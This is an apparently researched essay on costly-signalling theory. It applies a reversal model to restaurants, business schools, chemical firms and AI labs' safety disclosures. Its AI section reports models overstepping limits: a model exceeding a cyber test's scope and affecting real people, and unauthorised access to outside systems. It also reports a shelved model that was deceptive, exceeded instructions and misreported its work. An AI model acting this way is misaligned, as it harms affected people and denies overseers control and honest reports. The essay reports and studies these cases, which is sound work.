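When signals were noisy, weak workers more often tried to pass as strong by choosing a middling effort. With exact signals, an effort between 40 and 50 should reveal that a worker is weak, and weak workers chose one only 6% of the time. With noise, a manager might attribute a middling result to bad luck, and the share rose to 39%. Noise also raised the share of all workers who chose more than their least costly level of effort from 48% to 63%.

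Managers adjusted too. They were more likely to hire when the signal was higher, but noise made them respond less to differences in the signal, giving more credit to poor results and less to good ones. The signal at which they were 50% likely to hire was within about one unit of the best cutoff in three conditions and three units below it in the fourth. They still made many mistakes. When one-third of workers were strong and signals were exact, managers hired 23% of weak workers and 61% of strong ones, whereas theory predicts that they would hire only the strong workers, and all of them.

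Managers could learn this because a high signal was always evidence of a strong worker, and they learned each worker's type and true effort after every period. Heinsalu's receivers have to reverse how they interpret the signal partway through, usually without learning the truth.

*Noisy signaling* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) reports an experiment that varied the level of noise. High-quality senders who were trying to set themselves apart put in more effort as noise increased, as the paper's theory predicts. But participants also tended to shift from separation to pooling, where effort conveys nothing. The theory allows both equilibria at intermediate and high levels of noise, and a 2009 version of the paper describes noise as selecting between them in practice.

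This looks like the opposite of Jeitschko and Normann's finding that noise produced more signalling, but the payoffs differ. Jeitschko and Normann's workers could go slightly beyond their least costly effort at almost no extra cost, so with noise a little signalling was always worthwhile. In the experiment by de Haan and colleagues, both types had the same ideal effort and every unit of signalling was costly. Heinsalu's model shares these features, so the drift towards pooling is probably the better guide to it. That drift suggests that people might settle on the equilibrium in which nobody makes an effort, even where the reversal is possible.

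De Haan and colleagues also found that participants separated when noise was small and receivers started out pessimistic, although their model has no separating equilibrium under those conditions. Separation probably fails in the model because strong senders can reduce their effort and still be recognised as strong. If receivers expect efforts of 0 from weak senders and 10 from strong ones, they will set their cutoff near 5, and a strong sender can safely drop to 7. Receivers then come to expect 7 and lower the cutoff, and this continues until weak senders also find it worthwhile to meet it. A simple model of learning and imitation accounted for the participants' stable behaviour. A pattern can therefore persist without being an equilibrium, and proving that an equilibrium exists does not show that people will play it.

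### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have senders build a reputation through repeated noisy effort, or to include a signal whose correct interpretation reverses during play, so Heinsalu's reversal seems to be untested in the laboratory. Si and Zhou's review of noisy signalling cites experiments by Jeitschko and Normann and by de Haan and colleagues, but only theoretical work on signalling that continues over time.

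The noiseless example in Heinsalu's preprint would make a simple test, but it needs changing first because small mistakes would push play away from its equilibrium. In that equilibrium, a third of low-cost senders work in the first round, and the low-cost type is indifferent between working and idling. If only a fifth worked, receivers who saw effort would lower their belief that the sender was low-cost from 0.25 to 0.17. A low-cost sender would then get 1.2 from working and 2.0 from idling, so even fewer would work, and high-cost senders would soon stop too. If half of the low-cost senders worked instead, the rest would want to join them. The worked example with noise does not have this flaw, because a high-cost lab wants to do more whenever receivers expect too little of it.

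Two changes would make the test more stable. A computer could play one-third of the low-cost senders, always working in the first round and idling afterwards. The experimenters could also lower the effort needed to keep a good reputation after idling, from 8/9 to 0.6.

The experiment would otherwise keep the example's even split of types and its unit costs of 1 and 2. Each sender chooses an effort of 0.5 or 0 in the first round, and 0.6 or 0 in later rounds. After each choice, a human receiver who sees the sender's whole record states the probability that the sender is low-cost. The sender earns that probability minus the cost of effort, and the receiver earns more for accurate estimates. After each round, the match has a 90% chance of continuing, which gives ten rounds on average and takes the place of discounting.

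| | Works in the first round | Idles in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost sender | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 1 + 0 = 1.0 |
| Low-cost sender | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0 | 1 + 9 × (1 − 0.6) = 4.6 |

These are the payoffs if everyone plays the reversal. High-cost senders clearly prefer to work first, and low-cost senders to idle first and work later. A high-cost sender who idled first would give up, because they would have to pay 1.2 a round to protect a reward of 1.

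In a competing equilibrium, everyone works in the first round because receivers would take idling as a sign of high costs. Low-cost senders earn 4.5 in this equilibrium, so they have little reason to experiment with idling. Participants would probably start there, just as nearly all of Feltovich and colleagues' strong students began with good grades. The experimenters could run some sessions without computer senders to see whether people find the reversal, and begin others with computer senders that play it to see whether people keep it going.

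A control condition would fix each sender's reputation after the first round. Effort would then be a single choice with the same reward for both types, so the standard proof would rule out high-cost participants working more than low-cost ones. If they did so only when later rounds counted, future scrutiny would be the likely cause. Receivers' estimates would provide a separate test, because receivers should treat idling as good news in the first round but as bad news in the second if the sender had idled before.

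The experimenters would also have to decide whether participants keep their type from one match to the next. *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment* (2021) compares senders who get a new type every period with senders who keep one throughout. Changing types would let participants learn what both kinds of sender face, but permanent types would be closer to the position of an AI lab, which directly experiences only its own costs.

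If people could play this version, the next experiment would hide effort and show receivers only incidents. That would test Heinsalu's main model, including whether noise leads participants to make no effort.

### From students to firms

A successful test would show that people can learn to play the reversal when they know the payoffs and get plenty of practice, but not that firms do. Participants earned about $11 each in Feltovich and colleagues' experiment and about €13 in Jeitschko and Normann's. In the latter, workers' average choices cost them at most 5.6% of what they could have expected to earn, so they had little reason to correct small errors. An AI lab choosing how much safety work to do may have billions of dollars at stake.

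Experimenters can recruit people with more relevant experience than students. In *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment*, Potters and van Winden (2000) used both professional lobbyists and students in a series of signalling games. Jeitschko and Normann also cite work by David Cooper and John Kagel in which teams played signalling games much more strategically than individuals did, so an organisation might learn the reversal faster than a student would.

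But people within a firm have different interests, unlike a team that shares one payoff. Its lawyers may want to publish less than its researchers do, and its investors may care more about the next product than about its reputation in five years. Regulators can also punish an incident directly, whatever they infer from it about the firm's type, and a modest penalty is enough to eliminate the reversal in Heinsalu's worked example. An experiment could add fines or divided teams, but the scarcity of feedback would be hard to reproduce. The managers in Jeitschko and Normann's experiment each learned a worker's true type 20 times, whereas a regulator may never learn an AI lab's true safety costs.

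## Voluntary disclosure in other industries

Nobody records real firms' costs the way an experimenter can, but researchers can compare what firms disclose with an independent measure of how they perform. Researchers usually expect better firms to disclose more, and some markets fit that pattern. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) note in *Incomplete Disclosure* that before a 1990 US law on nutrition labels, many low-fat salad dressings had a label and most fattier ones did not. Their own study of restaurants in Arizona found an exception among the best performers.

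### Restaurant hygiene grades

Maricopa County inspects its restaurants twice a year without warning. In October 2011 it introduced voluntary hygiene grades from A to D. Before starting, the inspector asked the manager whether the restaurant wanted a grade, which the county would then post online. A restaurant that declined appeared on the county's website as "not participating". The site still listed its violations and explained the grading rules, so a determined customer could work out the missing grade.

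Restaurants accepted a grade at only 58% of about 65,000 inspections up to March 2013, although posting was free and they could not alter the result. Milgrom's reasoning predicts that all but the worst restaurants would post, yet nearly half of the inspections without a posted grade would have earned an A.

An A required no serious violations, such as faults in cooking or handwashing, and no more than three minor ones. Bederson and colleagues split each grade into a stronger and a weaker half. A strong A had no violations, and a weak A had one to three minor ones. The table covers the latest inspection of each of 19,719 restaurants.

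| Inspection result | Share that posted the grade |
|---|---|
| Strong A | 60% |
| Weak A | 67% |
| Strong B | 47% |
| Weak B | 42% |
| Strong C or D | 30% |
| Weak C or D | 23% |

Posting becomes rarer as results get worse, except at the top, where weak As are posted more often than strong As. That gap narrows from 7 points to 5 after controlling for the date, chain membership and a few other factors, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

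One of six explanations Bederson and colleagues considered is that posting has some hidden burden, such as the trouble of finding the manager. If better restaurants gain more from posting, this explains why posting declines from A to D, but not why restaurants with a strong A would post less than those with a weak A.

Managers had to commit to posting before the inspection, but fear of a bad result does not seem to explain why top restaurants posted less often. A-grade restaurants that posted had, if anything, more erratic records than those that did not. Sorting restaurants by their previous inspection, whose result managers already knew, also showed a dip in posting of about 2 points at the top.

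Restaurants whose last posted grade was an A were about 41 percentage points more likely to post again than other restaurants with similar results. This is evidence against the idea that restaurants also stay silent to avoid creating an expectation that they will always post, or that they play safe by not posting again once they have an A on display.

Public attention did affect whether restaurants posted their grades. Those inspected in the scheme's first three months, when local newspapers covered it, were still about 6 percentage points more likely to post at their latest inspection. This helps to explain who posted, but not why restaurants with strong As held back from posting.

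The two remaining explanations are harder to separate. Customers may already know that the best restaurants are clean, which would make a grade redundant, or the best restaurants may be countersignalling. Bederson and colleagues matched 42% of the restaurants to the customer review site Yelp. Their estimates imply that strong As were 3 percentage points less likely than weak As to post their grades among restaurants with 60 reviews or fewer, and 30 points less likely among those with more. Good ratings also widened the gap, from about 2 points to 18.

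Bederson and colleagues did not find that a good reputation also discouraged restaurants with Bs from posting their grades, as it should have if reputation simply made grades redundant. They concluded that most restaurants used grades to look better than those below them, while some of the best relied on their reviews and left posting grades to restaurants that needed it.

This is probably the best of the six explanations, but it has a weak point. In the theory, a middling sender publishes because it doesn't know what receivers will hear about it. A weak A with hundreds of good reviews has little reason to worry about that, yet popular weak As were slightly more likely to post than unpopular ones. Bederson and colleagues treat the reviews in their 2014 Yelp data as something restaurants could not foresee when they chose whether to post, but a popular restaurant must have foreseen a good deal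 of them. The reviews are also mostly about food and service, and in the study the correlation with hygiene was only 0.17 for good ratings and 0.08 for popularity.

The study also does not show that customers understood what a missing letter grade meant. In an interview for *When less is more* (2018), a research summary from the American Economic Association, Jin worried that a system in which half the restaurants have a letter and half do not would just confuse people.

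The restaurant evidence is relevant to AI labs mainly because it shows that the best performers can stay silent outside experiments too. Restaurants can post their hygiene grades for free, and an inspector assigns them, whereas an AI lab writes most of its own disclosures at some expense. Heinsalu's reversal is also about who does the work, and the restaurants that posted less were not doing less work, since their kitchens were cleaner.

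### Business schools and their rankings

The tendency of top performers not to disclose is much stronger among business schools. In *Strategic Disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2014) checked the main web pages of 240 US business schools in spring 2012 for any mention of a ranking, and compared the results with each school's overall position in the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking. The counts below are back-calculated from their estimates.

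| Position in *U.S. News* | Schools | Schools that displayed a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 (with ties) | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| 11–25 | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| 26–50 | 24 | 21 (88%) |
| 51–75 | 29 | 22 (76%) |
| 76 and below | 33 | 22 (67%) |
| Unranked | 128 | 84 (66%) |

Adding a line to a website costs almost nothing, so differences in cost cannot explain much of why some schools publish their rank and others don't. Luca and Smith favour countersignalling as the explanation. Applicants already think highly of a school like Stanford, so it can show confidence by not mentioning its rank, while a school ranked 40th needs to distinguish itself from one ranked 90th.

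They also found that schools with more coverage in the *New York Times* displayed rankings less often. Doubling coverage lowers the chance of display by about 3 percentage points. The paper's text overstates this effect by attributing a 4.1-point drop to a 1% increase in coverage, when the 4.1 estimate is for the logarithm of coverage.

Top-ranked schools also tended not to display credentials that many other schools had. The Princeton Review publishes an unordered list of about 300 good business schools. None of the top 50 schools mentioned being on it, but 30% of unranked schools did. Almost every school in the sample had accreditation from the field's main accrediting body, which 78% of unranked schools advertised and none of the top ten did. As with false modesty, an easily earned credential does least for schools that could earn a harder one. Of the schools that displayed any ranking,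 72% obscured it, for instance by writing "top 20" when they were 20th or by quoting a ranking from an old year.

It is again hard to tell countersignalling from indifference. A famous school may leave out its rank because everyone already knows it, without expecting the omission to impress anyone. Luca and Smith reply that rankings influence applicants to top schools more than most applicants, so a top school that leaves out its rank gives up something of value. That makes indifference less likely, but they did not observe how applicants interpreted the omission.

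A more recent study by Chris Moos at Oxford is more relevant because it looks at applicants. Moos (2026), in *3 things your school should do to perform best across rankings*, describes using score submissions for the GMAT, a business-school entrance test, to see how rankings and accreditations affect interest in a school. According to Poets&Quants' *In the Rankings Game, B-Schools Can Lose by Gaining* (2026), prospective students did not necessarily think less of a school because it was absent from a ranking. The article also reports that a lower-status school may benefit from staying out, because its imperfections then go unexamined.

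Heinsalu's high-cost sender also wants to avoid examination, but it has to work to do so, whereas a school can do nothing. In the terms of Heinsalu's model, a ranking is closer to a good event that a school seeks than to an incident it tries to prevent, and the reversal does not occur with good events.

### Responsible Care

Firms can also disclose something about themselves by joining a voluntary scheme. The US chemical industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care in 1989, after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but the programme set no limits on pollution. Each firm assessed its own progress, and the programme did not require outside checks. At the time of King and Lenox's study, *Industry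 Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical firms and 3,606 of their plants from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members of the industry's Responsible Care program. King and Lenox weighted each plant's reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals by toxicity and compared the total with the amount predicted for a plant of that size and type. A plant that released more than predicted counted as dirty, and a firm's score was the average for its plants.

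Dirtier firms were more likely to be members. For a firm with an average chance of belonging, about 8.6%, the estimates imply that being one standard deviation dirtier than its peers raised the chance to about 12%, while being in a part of the industry that was one standard deviation dirtier raised it to about 20%. Large and well-known firms also joined more often.

Members improved more slowly than non-members after 1990. Non-members' yearly rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by less than 2. Members also fell behind slightly each year on the measure that compares firms with their peers. That result is not statistically significant when the analysis compares each firm only with itself over time, a test that depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore say only that the programme does not seem to have helped.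 They also note that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

They explain who joined by arguing that membership worked as a smoke screen. Outsiders could not easily tell members apart, so a dirty firm gained some of the clean firms' good name and some protection against future accusations. This is pooling, but the worse firms had more to gain from it. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the programme had few costs and no enforcement (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). A manager at one member company told the newspaper that the firm believed in the programme's goals.

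The results for accidents were different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership in the programme cut accidents by 69%, a reduction of about 3 a year per 100 plants. To separate the effect of joining from existing differences between members and non-members, they used regulators' pressure over pollution, which pushed firms to join but should not have affected accidents directly. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 a year per 100 plants.

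The true effect on accidents is therefore uncertain, but both estimates favour the members. Membership may have been a bad sign about a firm's emissions and a good sign about its accident record in the same years. An outsider who took it as a sign that the firm was generally careful would then have been wrong about one or the other.

The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which should have made membership harder to fake. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. An auditor who checks that a firm has the right procedures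 may learn little about its results.

Responsible Care is a good analogy for an industry-wide safety commitment that labs sign without outside enforcement. It also comes closer than restaurants or business schools to showing worse senders signalling more. But the signal was easy to send, and the firms that sent it improved no faster than those that didn't, whereas Heinsalu's high-cost sender prevents more incidents than its rival for a time.

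An accident at one chemical firm can harm other firms, because investors and the public judge the industry as a whole. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this spillover grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had set up a body to regulate itself. So people came to infer less about other firms from the same kind of accident because the industry's institutions had changed, rather than any one firm's reputation.

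### The dispute over environmental reports

Environmental reports are the closest of these cases to AI labs' safety disclosures. The company writes the report, chooses much of what goes into it, and mixes promises with figures that outsiders can only partly check. Economists usually expect good environmental performers to disclose more, because poor performers cannot easily produce the same evidence. Other researchers expect the opposite, because poor performers face more public pressure to explain themselves.

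Studies disagree on whether companies with better environmental records disclose more. Patten (2002), in *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, found that US companies with worse records on toxic releases disclosed more. Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, studied 191 firms in the five most polluting US industries and found that better performers disclosed more. They also reported some patterns that looked like attempts by firms to defend their legitimacy, which the economic theory of voluntary disclosure could not explain.

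Researchers disagree partly because they count different things as disclosure. *Do environmental disclosures in U.S. annual reports differ by environmental performance?* (2000) compared the 1992 annual reports of ten companies that *Fortune* magazine had named as environmental leaders with those of ten it had named as laggards. The laggards made significantly more mandatory disclosures. A company with polluted sites to clean up must by law report more, whether or not it is willing to be open. Clarkson and colleagues counted only voluntary disclosures and scored their content with a new index.

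Suppose a dirty firm publishes four pages on the environment, three of them required by law, and a clean firm publishes three pages, one of them required. The dirty firm has disclosed more in total, but the clean firm has volunteered twice as much. Two researchers could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about which firm discloses more, if one counts every page and the other counts only the voluntary ones.

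A poor performer can publish a longer but less informative report by choosing what to disclose. Kim and Cheng (2024), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, found that US firms with poor environmental records disclosed more information that would not affect their finances and less that would. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, by Marquis and Toffel, describes firms around the world that seem open because they report their relatively harmless impacts while hiding their true performance, and examines how closer scrutiny deters this.

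Researchers also measure performance in different ways. *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, a working paper with the same main title as Patten's article, reviews earlier studies and says this is probably why their findings conflict. A firm that releases 100 tonnes of waste on sales of $10 billion pollutes more in total than one that releases 20 tonnes on sales of $1 billion, but less per dollar of sales. Large firms also tend to publish more about everything, so in a study that uses total emissions, the effect of size on disclosure can easily look like an effect of bad performance.

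The approach of Clarkson and colleagues is better for studying signalling, since a firm reveals nothing about its type by obeying a reporting law that binds everyone. Their result supports the standard prediction, at least among heavy polluters, and is consistent with the finding that poor performers often say more overall. Ranking AI labs by the number or length of their safety documents would run into the same problem.

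### Performance and cost

These studies all sort firms by how well they perform, while Heinsalu's types differ in what effort costs them. A firm that performs well may have low or high effort costs. For example, a spotless restaurant may have a new kitchen that is easy to keep clean, or it may have an awkward old kitchen that it cleans twice as often because its customers are demanding.

The gap matters more than usual here because, under the reversal, the high-cost sender works harder and has fewer incidents in the early-career phase. A researcher who sorted firms by their incident records would therefore put many high-cost firms among the good performers. The reversal would then be compatible with a finding that good performers disclose either more or less. None of the four cases can settle whether high-cost firms ever did more.

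A better test would need something that makes effort more expensive for some firms without changing what they gain from a good reputation. The age of a restaurant's building might work for hygiene, or a chemical plant's distance from the nearest waste-treatment site for pollution. Researchers would check whether the firms with higher costs had fewer violations before their first public failure and more after it. Maricopa's inspection records and the chemical industry's emissions reports both follow the same sites for years, so half of the data already exists.

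## Whether AI developers' disclosures meet the model's conditions

Researchers who write about costly signals in AI rely mostly on theory and individual cases, because AI labs lack the long public records that exist for restaurant inspections and chemical plants. The labs have only a few years of documents and a small number of known incidents. These researchers also draw more on international relations than on economics, because many of them want to know how rival states could reassure each other.

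### The case for costly signals

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It defined a "costly signal" as a statement or action for which the sender will lose something if it breaks its word, and described four kinds.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only on breaking a public promise | A public commitment to test models |
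| Sunk costs | At the start | Building facilities for testing |
| Instalment costs | Later, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can offset them | Investing in models that people can interpret |

Sunk-cost signals are most like education in Spence's model, because workers bear the cost of education whatever happens later. A lab that ties its hands with a promise is penalized only if it breaks the promise. Such a promise distinguishes low-cost labs from high-cost ones only if a high-cost lab would expect to break it and be penalized.

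CSET compared a signal from OpenAI with one from Anthropic. In 2023, OpenAI published a long system card about the risks of its GPT-4 model, but the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed the card. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSET thought the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible because it meant giving up revenue.

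This is consistent with Spence's reasoning, but it leaves out what the same delay would have cost another lab. A young company with few customers may lose little by waiting. The delay reveals Anthropic's type only if it would have cost a high-cost lab more than the resulting reputation was worth.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, counts anything visible about a lab as a possible signal, including what the lab leaves unsaid. On this view, an ethics statement shows good intentions only if labs that make such statements behave better than labs that don't.

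Rosenstock starts from a game in which one player sees a coin land and sends one of two messages to another player, who has to work out the result. Either message can come to mean heads, and a convention with a small early advantage can spread until everyone uses it. The incidents in Heinsalu's model are similar because they can count for or against a lab under the same costs and rewards. Rosenstock also describes a dilemma in designing safety signals: labs can send cheap ones without changing what they do, but expensive ones may make them uncompetitive.

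In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use CSET's four kinds of cost to ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that an aggressive state would willingly bear the costs of appearing peaceful now if it expected overwhelming power later. A high-cost lab that hoped for an unbeatable commercial lead could likewise accept the costs of appearing safe. If that reputation were worth $50 billion to the lab, it would accept a delay that cost it $1 billion, so the same delay would not set a low-cost lab apart.

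Patell and Guest add that a signal about a government's intentions loses its value if the people in charge or their aims may change. The standard models and Heinsalu's all assume that types are fixed.

### The case that disclosures are publicity

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading lab give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He committed Anthropic to doing so and named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews labs' safety claims, as a possible evaluator.

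In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR cannot do this job and calls the proposal a "fig leaf". Some METR staff have close social ties to lab employees and share a workplace with a few of them. METR refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic could also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot end its regulator's oversight.

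Other critics focus on Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, argues that people who build a technology they think might destroy humanity must do everything they can to change the circumstances that lead them to build it. A delayed release is a small sacrifice by that standard.

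Gyges makes a strong case that METR could not stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous. The case that METR's reports are worthless is weaker, because METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public. However, METR agreed in its two most recent reviews that the risk was low, so a sceptic could reply that mild criticism is better publicity than praise.

Motive matters less in Spence's model than these critics suppose, because a disclosure made purely for publicity still distinguishes low-cost labs from high-cost ones if it would be too expensive for high-cost labs to copy. The critics' opponents will find it harder to show that any current disclosure is that expensive.

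### The verdicts

The table gives a verdict on whether each condition for Heinsalu's reversal holds when AI labs are the senders. A failed condition is fatal if the four-phase pattern cannot occur without it.

| Condition | Verdict | Is failure fatal? |
|---|---|---|
| Effort makes the signal rarer | Met by incidents that outsiders discover, doubtful for incidents that labs find, and not met by reports and frameworks | Yes |
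| Receivers see blurred results instead of effort | Met | No, but the result then depends on arbitrary beliefs |
| The high-cost lab gives up under scrutiny | Unknown, but unlikely in full | Probably |
| Receivers mainly reward type, and incidents do little direct harm | Probably not met | Yes |
| A lab's type lasts | Doubtful | Unclear |
| A lab knows its type | Roughly met | Only if labs know almost nothing |
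| Labs cannot produce incidents at will | Not met when labs publish their own | Yes, unless low-cost labs would also rather avoid scrutiny |
| An early incident leads to scrutiny | Partly met | Yes |
| Effort has no value apart from reputation | Not met | Yes |

### Whether effort prevents the signal

System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports do not fit the model, because producing them takes effort. Heinsalu reports that when effort makes the signal more frequent, the high-cost sender never exerts more effort than the low-cost sender.

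A defender of the theory could answer that publication, unlike a breakthrough, is not random. Outsiders can see whether a lab has published a report, much as receivers see effort in Heinsalu's noiseless example, where the reversal occurs. But that example depends on what receivers would believe if they saw a level of effort that no lab chooses, and Heinsalu introduced noise to remove this weakness.

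Incidents fit the model's conditions better, especially when outsiders find them. On 4 August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had misbehaved during a test of its hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. More careful training would presumably have made this less likely.

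Incidents that a lab finds in its own records are more complicated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of its models' tests and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some tests with internet access. Those tests contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

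The public therefore hears about more incidents when a lab searches harder. Suppose one lab has 4 incidents in a year and finds 3, while another has 10 and finds 1. If both publish what they find, the safer lab appears to have three times as many incidents.

In Heinsalu's notation, if labs discover and publish only a share s of their incidents, the public sees incidents at the rate s × [λ(1 − e) + d]. Safety effort on prevention lowers the bracketed term, while effort on searching for incidents raises s. If searching has the larger effect, extra effort makes public incidents more frequent, and Heinsalu's impossibility result also applies to them.

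Testing can also create the incidents. All four of Anthropic's cases, and the one at the UK institute, happened during cybersecurity tests deliberately run without the usual safeguards. A lab that never ran such tests would have had none of these incidents. Failures that customers or other outsiders run into during ordinary use therefore meet the condition most easily.

### Whether receivers see only blurred results

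Outsiders cannot see safety effort clearly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that labs do not usually make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a published test of good behaviour may only have learned to do well on that test.

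OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when it added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that an AI model is reliable. In Heinsalu's model, an absence of failures is the kind of evidence that changes beliefs slowly.

METR's reviews show how different a safety case can look with better access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on misalignment (models having aims their developer did not intend) on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR, using only the internal version, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

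Their best guess was that Anthropic had correctly called the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

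It is similarly hard to check whether labs keep their commitments. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from models available in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research since its previous report. Outsiders will struggle to establish that a lab has broken a promise tied to a threshold if they cannot tell whether a model has crossed it and the lab can revise it.

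In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, so readers at least knew some was missing.

In Milgrom's account of disclosure, buyers who can see that a salesman is withholding something assume the worst. People judging an AI lab have less reason to do so, because even a lab with excellent safety results might withhold information to keep its research methods from rivals. However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions noted in the text.

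The condition is met, but real receivers know less than those in Heinsalu's model, who know the rates λ and d and can work out how much effort to expect from each type. Nobody outside a lab has reliable estimates of any of these, so outsiders' beliefs are not guaranteed to be right on average.

### Whether safety work costs enough

Safety work can delay a product. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. In *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Axios suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over such concerns. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days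 after its warning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached OpenAI's critical level and described stronger protections against misuse.

OpenAI went further with the next version, confirming on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed a high level of deception and tended to exceed instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting what it had done.

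Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a textbook costly signal, but its cost is hard to estimate. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so its customers already had new products. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI lost what it had spent developing the cancelled version and perhaps a month or so of extra sales.

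A high-cost lab might well have made the same decision, because a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports what it has done is a poor product for anyone who wants it to work unsupervised. The news also reflected both well and badly on OpenAI, since it revealed that the company had trained a more deceptive model but was willing to shelve it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the cancellation before the company confirmed it, so OpenAI may not have intended it as a signal, although workers in Spence's model need not intend their education as one either.

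Amodei has described a longer delay at Anthropic. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but, until June, gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Amodei estimated that waiting for stronger safeguards probably used up a good part of a several-month lead. The delay was one of nine decisions that he listed as good for safety and bad for business. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the decisions were expensive, but argues that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

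Heinsalu's reversal occurs only if the high-cost lab finds safety work so expensive that, under scrutiny, even the first bit of effort is not worth making.

A small amount of safety work is often cheap, though. A lab can rerun an existing test or add a standard filter for dangerous requests. Even a badly placed lab would probably keep doing these things after an incident, at least to have something to show a regulator. Heinsalu's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a weaker version of the reversal might still hold if that lab cut back rather than stopping, but Heinsalu doesn't prove that it would.

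### Who rewards a reputation for safety

In Heinsalu's model, all receivers have the same belief about a sender, and the sender's reward rises with that belief. AI labs, however, face several audiences that want different things. According to Amodei, rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards to win customers away. A regulator might take the same safeguards as evidence of care, while an investor might wonder about the lost sales.

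Even people who care about safety can disagree about a lab's record. Amodei listed the nine decisions in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine criticisms of Anthropic covering the same year. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin's criticisms included $500 billion in computing deals and a new version of Anthropic's safety framework that dropped commitments to slow down or stop on its own. Amodei replied that the deals were ordinary business and that the framework needed flexibility.

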